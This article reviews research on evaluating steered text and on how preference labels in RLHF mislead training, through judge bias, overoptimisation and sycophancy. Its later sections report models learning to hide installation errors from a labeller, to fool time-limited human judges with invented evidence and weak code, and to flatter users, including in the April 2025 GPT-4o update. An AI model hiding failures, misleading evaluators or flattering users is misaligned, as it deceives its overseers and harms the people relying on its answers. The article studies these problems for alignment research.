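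A consistent bias does less harm when researchers compare methods, because it affects all of them. The judge's strictness is also unlikely to explain DiffMean's fluency score of 0.03. When the judge gave a reply 0 for fluency, people gave it 0.44 on average, though there were only nine such replies. Since the judge tended to be generous about instructions, an average instruction score of 0.15 is strong evidence that the replies ignored them. Small differences between two fluent methods are much less reliable.

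In LIFT-Bench, the judge's decisions had an F1 score of 0.73 against human decisions. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive decisions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Such a judge can separate GPT-5 nano from GPT-5.5 on the outlined documents, where their scores differ by 0.37, but a lead of 0.01 is very weak evidence that one model is better.

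Judge models may also favour text that resembles their own. In Castillo and colleagues' test, the judge model also wrote the examples that DiffMean and some other methods learned each concept from. The prompting methods didn't use those examples, so any such preference could have put them at a disadvantage. The comparison with human ratings doesn't show whether this happened, because it pools replies from different methods.

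Some of these problems are avoidable. SteerEval used a model judge even at level 3, where a program could have searched for "hooray", and its researchers warn that judges can give too much or too little credit for fine details. Chang and colleagues used formulas so that a judge's mistakes couldn't be counted as the model's. But formulas can also be poor measures. Their formality score depends on the mix of parts of speech, so a letter with plenty of nouns may score as formal and still strike a landlord as rude.

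### What a sound test should include

A test of control should start with one task and change only the request. For the tenant's letter, researchers could ask for slightly more formal, much more formal and less formal versions, plus a baseline with no request about formality. They should also try combinations that users rarely ask for, because Chang and colleagues found larger errors there.

Each result needs separate scores for the requested change, for qualities that should stay the same, and for whether the letter still serves its purpose. If the control has a strength setting, researchers should publish results across its whole range. They should choose the setting for the final comparison using examples that are not part of that comparison and a rule that takes all the scores into account. Programs should check whatever they can, such as the length and the date. Where a judge is necessary,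 people should rate a sample of the same kind of output, including the broken text that strong steering can produce.

The wording of requests should vary too. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) measured how adding single adjectives to a prompt affected the accuracy of five models on multiple-choice questions. "Academic" was among the most helpful words for OpenAI's o3 and the most harmful for GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-4o-mini, moving the instruction from the start of the prompt to the end changed the average effect of "academic" from −0.6 to +0.9 percentage points. Effects this small may be partly noise, and accuracy doesn't measure whether a model does what it's told. Still, a test with one wording and one model can't show whether the method or the wording caused the result.

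Finally, the person who made the request should judge some of the results, because they may know relevant facts that nobody else does. Only the tenant, for example, knows that her mother arrives on Friday. A program can confirm that her letter is formal and under 160 characters, and a careful judge can confirm that it reads well.

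## Why can a preference label miss what the user wants?

Suppose the company behind the tenant's chatbot adds her request to its training data. A labeller reads "Write to my landlord about the broken boiler", compares a long, courteous draft with a short, blunt one, and picks the long one. The preference label records that choice but not the reason. The labeller had no way to know that the tenant needed the boiler working by Friday. More information can be lost while the labeller compares the drafts, and nobody yet knows how the landlord will react to either.

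### Guessing the purpose

Most labellers judge requests that someone else wrote. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told their labellers to imagine they had sent the prompt themselves and to rate how happy they would be with each response. The instructions added that the prompt would usually make the task clear. That assumption was reasonable for the study's tasks, which included summarising news articles and describing products, but it works less well for the tenant. A labeller who imagines being her has to invent her circumstances, and may assume that her landlord answers polite letters.

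Labellers can report that a request is unclear, as InstructGPT's labellers sometimes did, but only if they notice that it is. They would probably not report the boiler request, because it seems complete.

The model could fix this by asking the tenant whether there is a deadline, which comparing the two drafts can't reveal. But a labeller may well rate the question below a finished letter, because it looks less helpful and the labeller can't answer it for the tenant. In Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue test, GPT-4 likewise preferred a flawed answer to a clarifying question. A fairer comparison would let the person who made the request answer the question and then judge the resulting letter. Bai and colleagues came close to this with their chat window, though many of their labellers had made up the task.

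### Trade-offs that the instructions leave open

A labeller who has guessed the purpose must still weigh the drafts against each other on qualities such as courtesy and brevity. Hosking and colleagues told the labellers who gave overall scores to use "whatever criteria you think are important". InstructGPT's labellers had explicit priorities, but these changed between training and the final evaluation, so a careful labeller could have ranked the same two answers in opposite orders at the two stages.

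A choice doesn't show how the labeller settled such a conflict, so Hosking and colleagues tried to infer it statistically. One group of labellers checked 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. A separate group gave the same texts overall scores from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, though these appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts.

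The weight on factual errors may be low because the people giving scores didn't mind the errors, or because they didn't see them. Written critiques would help to distinguish these explanations. A developer also learns more from a comment such as "too long to send as a text" than from a click on the shorter draft. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues suggested collecting such descriptions. However, people can only criticise what they notice, and writing a critique takes longer than clicking.

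A rubric, or list of criteria, can direct labellers' attention. In Hosking and colleagues' study, labellers who used a list to check for errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than scores from people who hadn't seen the list. The list changed what people valued, or at least what they looked for, so whoever writes a rubric has a good deal of influence over the labels.

Labellers also had trouble judging each criterion separately. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the answer irrelevant but no less accurate, yet labellers were more likely to say that it contained factual errors or contradicted itself. They were not more likely to say that it was repetitive or badly formatted. The researchers suspect that a poor first impression influenced some of the more specific judgements.

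### Judging by tone and length

Checking facts takes time, and a labeller who doesn't know the subject may instead judge an answer by how it sounds. The 2019 labellers who favoured copied sentences may have taken a similar shortcut.

To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make five models answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Labellers marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

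| Style | According to labellers | According to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style requested | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The labellers got the order backwards, finding the most errors in the cautious answers, which had the fewest. Those answers had fewer errors partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The labellers missed most of the errors in the authoritative answers. Their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay suggests they worked quickly. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical labeller spent less than three minutes on a pair and its whole list of possible errors.

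The researchers based their own figures on only about 60 answers per style and acknowledge that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is therefore uncertain, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to explain in the same way. The models date from 2023, so their error rates are out of date, but the misplaced trust was the labellers' mistake.

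Confident answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show which caused which, since good answers may sound more assured. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

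They suggest using trained and well-motivated labellers, or combining several people's judgements carefully. A simple average would not remove a liking for confident prose that most labellers share. Experts should do better on facts. A housing lawyer would notice if the letter misstated the landlord's legal duties, but would still not know about Friday.

Length is another feature that anyone can judge at a glance. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three preference datasets. In one of them, WebGPT, human labellers compared long answers to questions and preferred the longer one 55.7% of the time. This slight preference may be partly justified, because longer answers can be more informative.

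The reward model exaggerated the labellers' preference for longer answers. Among answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72. PPO then raised the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens, and length accounted for 98% of the increase in reward. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model learned little from most pairs, and that its confident predictions, right or wrong, usually favoured the longer answer. In this case, much of the bias towards length arose during training, after the labelling was done. Length mattered less on questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where it accounted for about half of the increase in reward.

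The researchers then dispensed with the reward model and rewarded length alone:

reward = 1 − | length / target length − 1 |

A formula that scores answers by length, with a target of 156 tokens, gives 1 to a 156-token answer and 0.5 to a 78-token answer. On WebGPT's questions, the policy trained on this formula beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may also favor long answers. But length can't be the whole explanation, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty stopped the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to learn to be more descriptive.

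They also tried removing labels until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT this removed the correlation with length, but the reward model then picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. It worked well on Stack Exchange, where the policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's and the judges preferred them to the usual PPO answers 57% of the time. Removing a bias helps only if the reward model can learn something else from the remaining labels.

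### Facts that the labeller cannot see

Even a patient expert can judge only what is on the screen. A labeller comparing drafts of a letter to a landlord, for example, doesn't know whether the landlord has already ignored two polite ones. The problem is worse when the model also takes actions, because the labeller may see only a report of the work.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, adapt the Bradley-Terry model to this situation. The labeller no longer compares the true rewards of two pieces of work. Instead, the labeller considers what might have happened in each case, given what is visible, and compares the average rewards:

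P(A chosen over B) = σ( expected reward of A − expected reward of B )

Here σ is the logistic function, and each expected reward depends on the labeller's beliefs. (The full formula also has a constant for how consistently the labeller chooses.)

In one example, an assistant has installed the drivers for a graphics card and can try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. The labeller sees only a log, in which the ordinary install command records success or failure. A variant of the command discards error messages, so a failed installation doesn't appear there.

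In this example, the reward is 0 for stopping after installing the drivers, −5 for a visible failure and −6 for a hidden one, which includes a one-point penalty for concealment. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean that the assistant stopped or that it hid a failure. If the labeller thinks these are equally likely, the expected reward is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−6), or −3.

| What happened | True reward | Reward the labeller expects |
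|---|---|---|
| Assistant stopped without trying | 0 | −3 |
| Installation failed, error visible | −5 | −5 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −6 | −3 |

The hidden failure is the worst outcome, but it looks better to the labeller than the visible one. Successful installations look the same with either command, so the policy does best by always discarding errors. Training would favour the command that shows errors only if the labeller were more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that silence meant a hidden failure.

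A more suspicious labeller causes a different problem. At 90% suspicion, stopping has an expected reward of −5.4, which is worse than a visible failure. If the installation is likely to fail, the assistant should stop, but training teaches it to try anyway so that the log contains an error message. Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that, under their assumptions, if hidden information leads RLHF away from the truly best policy, the resulting policy shows at least one of these faults. The same applies to DPO, because it learns from the same choices.

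Collecting more labels would not help, since the labeller in this example already reasons consistently from the log. Training could instead account for the labeller's beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed. Their method found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. In the fourth, which matches the table, the policy still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log with either command, so the labels don't show that the labeller would value the two differently.

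These simulations used a few possible events and an artificial labeller whose beliefs the researchers knew exactly. They show how honest labels can reward concealment, but not how often this happens with real assistants. A simpler remedy, where possible, is to show the labeller more, for example by running a program that uses CUDA. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting labellers question the model about what it did, although this requires a way to get truthful answers.

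### Choosing before the consequences are known

The labeller chose a draft of the tenant's letter long before Friday, when she will find out whether it worked. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested in *RLHS* whether training on later feedback would produce a better model.

In one study, researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and supplied about 10,000 preference labels for training. To train one version of the chatbot, Llama compared conversations as soon as they ended; to train the other, it compared them after learning how the purchase had turned out. In one example, none of the products had 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the shopper that two did,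 while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

The researchers then recruited 200 people and gave each a shopping scenario and one of two chatbots, both trained with DPO from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to return the product.

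The researchers also scored each outcome, giving 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying 25% more than that lowest price scored 0.8.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
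| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally immediately after the conversation, so labels collected then would have given almost no reason to choose one over the other. Users of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback were rating its promises, and their first ratings had no significant correlation with the outcome.

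Training used simulated outcomes, which may be wrong. A chatbot can raise a shopper's hopes by exaggerating, but it can't change the simulated outcome, because the simulation doesn't take the conversation as input. Training on these outcomes therefore doesn't reward the chatbot for misleading people.

The human study is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but only within a narrow setting. Its training labels came from a language model, so it doesn't measure how badly human labellers would have done. The outcome was also easy to check, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Judging the boiler letter in hindsight would require simulating the landlord, and a good letter can fail because the landlord is on holiday. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need a more adaptable method.

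### Whether preferences are the right target

In all these faults, the label misreports what the user wants. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that satisfying preferences would be the wrong aim even if the labels were accurate. They say people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing, and that some values can't be measured on a common scale. The tenant cares about having a warm flat and about staying on good terms with her landlord. She may not have decided how much of one she would give up for the other, but a reward model gives each letter a single score, which sets that trade-off for her. Her preferences may also change over time or differ between situations.

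Tan and colleagues accept learning a reward for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs. They argue that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow standards that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A good human assistant would ask the tenant about a deadline, so on this view a model should too, even if labellers prefer a finished letter.

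Defenders of preference labels can reply that comparisons are easily collected evidence of what users intend and don't have to define it. A doctor who asks whether it hurts more here or there doesn't mistake the answer for the illness. Developers need some evidence even if they have a written standard for assistants, because the standard won't settle which of two letters to a landlord is better. Labellers can also compare answers against a standard rather than by their own taste, as Ouyang and colleagues intended when they asked labellers to infer what the prompt's writer meant. Tan and colleagues themselves distinguish judgements about a particular norm from overall preferences, and they object that current methods mix the two.

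This argument supports collecting comparisons better than it supports how RLHF uses them. A doctor discounts a patient's answer if there is reason to think the patient is mistaken. Standard RLHF uses the KL penalty as a general precaution, but doesn't specifically adjust for a labeller who trusted a confident tone or couldn't see an error message. Lang and colleagues' model of beliefs and Liang and colleagues' use of hindsight both come closer to treating labels as evidence. The alternative of setting standards for the assistant is also difficult, because someone must write them and labellers or models must still interpret them.

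Another source of evidence is what people write themselves. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, point out that the answers people prefer and the answers people give are two different statistical targets. If h(y) is the probability that a person would write answer y, preference training that starts from a perfect imitation of people aims for:

p(y) = h(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

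This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with human writing as the reference model. The best policy matches human writing only if people like all the answers equally. Suppose people answer a question briefly 70% of the time and thoroughly 30% of the time, but give thorough answers a reward that is higher by 1. With β at 1, the best policy answers thoroughly 54% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models on answers from Reddit and two on answers from Stack Exchange, where people had both written the answers and voted on them. They trained each model once with all answers weighted equally and once with more weight on popular ones. All four models were worse at predicting unseen human answers when popular answers had more weight. Favouring unpopular answers also made them worse, and so did assigning the same unequal weights at random, in all 40 attempts. The loss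 therefore comes from unequal weighting in general and isn't evidence of anything odd about people's taste.

DPO had a similar effect on models first trained to imitate the human answers, and it moved their text away from human writing in all four cases. When the researchers started from ordinary chat models, DPO moved the text closer to human writing in three of four cases. Those models' text was further from human writing to begin with, and people wrote every answer in the training pairs.

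Sounding less like a person is often an improvement, because someone asking for an explanation may want more patience and detail than most people would offer. But the tenant may want a letter she will sign to sound like her. Yuan and colleagues measured how closely text resembled human writing in general, not whether users got what they wanted, and matching the average Reddit user wouldn't make the letter sound like her. A few of her earlier messages to the landlord would be better evidence of how she writes, and might show how he usually responds.

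## What happens when a model is trained hard for approval?

Training pushes a policy toward answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates by mistake. Suppose a reward model slightly overrates answers that compliment the user. Few ordinary answers contain compliments, so the error hardly affects the reward model's accuracy on stored labels. But compliments raise the policy's score, so training makes them more common until the error affects most of the policy's answers.

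The damage from training hard for approval depends on the kind of error in the scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first consider random error. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, and both follow bell curves, with a variance of 4 for quality and 1 for error. An answer that scores 5 points above average is then expected to be only 4 points better than average. A fifth of the apparent gain is error, but answers with higher scores still tend to be better.

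Quality falls only if the reward model is wrong more systematically. For example, it may give longer answers higher scores, so that the policy's answers grow far past the point where extra length helps. Gao and colleagues think such errors, on text unlike the training data, caused most of the decline in their experiments.

### Measuring overoptimisation against a known reward

OpenAI had already seen overoptimisation in its 2020 summarisation project, but measuring it precisely would take many human judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores, the "gold" scores, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one with the higher gold score.

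The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each one and checked the gold score as they went. Some runs used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. Others used best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Best-of-n leaves the policy itself unchanged, but the answers it keeps still have a KL divergence from the policy's usual answers:

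KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing from 4 answers gives 0.64 nats, and choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9.

With both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to each set of runs, the gain in gold score was:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start of training, which can't be right, though the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

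### Where the true reward peaks

Multiplying out the best-of-n formula gives R = ad − bd². The slope, a − 2bd, is positive at first and reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the true reward peaks at a²/(4b). The reward then falls, and the gain has disappeared by d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak.

The table uses invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.25, to show what this means in numbers of answers.

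| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Three quarters of the possible gain comes from the first six answers. In this example, a developer loses little by stopping well short of the peak, but going far past it takes much more computation and produces worse answers. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1).

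A developer can't use the formula to locate the peak without knowing a and b, and finding them requires measuring the true reward. But the constants changed smoothly with reward model size, so results from small reward models can help predict those from larger ones. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every size and b got smaller as the reward model grew. With larger reward models, more optimisation was therefore possible before quality fell, and quality reached a higher peak.

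More labels also helped, but only after about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less from the training, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty had an effect like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, it raised the reward model's score but didn't measurably improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also estimate that retraining the reward model on fresh labels k times would add b × d × ln k to the final gold score, if a and b stay the same each time.

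DPO and similar methods overoptimise too, although they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for length during training did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

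Gao and colleagues measured the damage when a reward model predicts its labellers' choices wrongly. They acknowledge that their setup leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. If labellers prefer answers that agree with them, even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward agreement.

### Whether people's choices favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%, the largest drop of the five, when the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted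 to being unsure.

One test of whether human labels could be responsible used 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model then predicted people's choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy on unseen pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

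Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of whether people chose it. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers. Optimising answers against the reward model for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, but this analysis doesn't separate that from agreeing with a user who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer supported it. Its measure is the share of pairs in which people chose the more supportive answer, minus the share in which they chose the less supportive one.

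| Claims | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Overall, people weakly prefer answers that support their claims, and in Anthropic's data this preference was stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Worryingly, users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts, clearly favoured answers that supported their invalid moral claims. Community Alignment, which collects judgements from people in five countries to study differences in values, shows a slight preference against such answers. The datasets differ in their people, prompts and instructions, any of which could explain the difference.

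Even when labels reward agreement because most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how the labels treat valid and invalid claims before training, and adjusting the labels' weights if necessary.

### When optimisation increases agreement

A weak preference in the labels can still have a large effect on the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate this effect for the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength β. Suppose the user is wrong, and the reference model agrees with them in a share p of its answers. The share then rises by:

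p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over answers that agree with the user, M₀ is the average over answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement increases whenever M₁ is larger than M₀.

Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler wrongly believes that the law lets her stop paying rent. The reference model agrees with her 20% of the time. Answers that agree get a reward of 1, and corrections get 0. Training raises agreement to 40% with β at 1 and to 65% with β at 0.5. If the reference model had agreed only 1% of the time, training with β at 1 would raise this to 2.7%. So a model that rarely makes the mistake before training has some protection against learning to make it often.

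Training doesn't always move the policy toward the kind of answer with the higher average reward. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, has a reward of 4. Agreement has the lower average reward, 0.4, and light training (β = 4) reduces it, making the model more honest. But under harder training (β = 1), M₁ is 6.4 and M₀ is 2.7, so agreement increases and the model becomes more sycophantic.

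Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. They generated 128 replies to each question, telling the model to agree with the user in half of them and to correct the user in the other half. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. As n increased, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

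Preference optimisation can therefore both encourage and discourage sycophancy, and the overall effect depends on the mix of questions. In this test, the model was more sycophantic after PPO than before it. But every question involved a mistaken user, so the test doesn't measure how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but didn't test, that people are more likely to reward agreement when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they hold the misconceptions those prompts contain. If they are right, this complicates the case for asking users rather than hired labellers. A tenant asking for legal advice knows her own circumstances, but she would also be the person least likely to notice that she has the law wrong.

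### More approval without more correct answers

People can reward a wrong answer because it persuades them, even when they have no stake in it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more persuasive, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the second, a programming model of similar size wrote a solution to a problem.

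For the questions, the researchers trained two policies, one on a reward model that had learned from judgements of similar arguments and the other on a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

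Thirty-five people recruited through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how RLHF changed the results.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
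|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The outputs became hardly any more correct. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it compares like with like. The policies had learned to pick out or invent evidence for wrong answers. Some programs passed every test a judge thought of but failed on harder inputs, and they were also more difficult to read.

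Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone. A technique that almost perfectly detects deliberately planted bad behaviour in another model did no better than chance on these. However, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes, so the judges relied heavily on the model's argument. The models are also small and date from 2023. The experiment shows that RLHF can widen the gap between looking right and being right when checking is hard, but a patient expert might be fooled less often.

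### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, described the training. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed the use of memory and newer data.

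Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Together, OpenAI believed, they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and gave no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the thumbs-up data. According to *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on InstructGPT, thought using such data at all was risky. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had raised the possibility that this kind of training could lead to something worse than flattery.

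OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The trial could hardly have caught the model's sycophancy, because it measured users' approval and the model had become too focused on winning that approval.

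Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behaviour or personality problems even when user trials look good, and to let volunteers try some models before launch. In training, it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This resembles the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues tested on shopping advice, though OpenAI didn't explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

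### What agreeable advice does to people

Users could see that something was wrong with the April update, but they may not notice milder sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open models.

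The first set of prompts contained 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. People's answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged these writers to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed them 51% of the time. The third set described harmful actions, such as forging a signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

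The paper's headline figure is that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do. This matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it probably means percentage points. The rates also count only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the action, and the models often did neither. For the typical model, that left 885 replies to the requests for advice and 1,432 to the harmful statements, out of 6,560.

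The Decoder describes one of the cases, in which someone asks whether it was wrong to hang rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular reply on Reddit explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined a dispute in which most people had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares participants who received sycophantic replies with those who received critical ones.

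| Outcome | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants still rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher for quality and were more willing to use that chatbot again. Using such ratings as labels would train a model to take the user's side. Participants trusted the replies less when told that an AI had written them, but neither telling them this nor making the replies sound less human weakened the effect on their judgement.

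The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants often read neutral replies as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than flattery making them overconfident. Greater confidence was a mistake by most people's standards in the imagined disputes, but in the real conflicts nobody had heard the other side, so some participants may have been right to feel surer of themselves. The study also measured only what people intended to do immediately afterwards, not whether they later apologised.

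### Other sources of sycophancy, and ways to reduce it

Preference training has also made models more truthful in some tests, as it did for most InstructGPT models on TruthfulQA, and it is not the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of older open models, from base models to finished assistants. Every base model already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and did so more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. This makes sense for a model that predicts text, since professors are more often right.

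When a user objected to a correct answer without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept the answer, but the fine-tuned versions gave it up more often. This was already true after supervised training on example answers, before any preference training. DPO then reduced the problem in one family of models and increased it in another. If the user also suggested a different answer, the fine-tuned models switched to it in 61 to 100% of cases.

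These models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering. Still, the results suggest that changing the preference labels alone won't remove all sycophancy.

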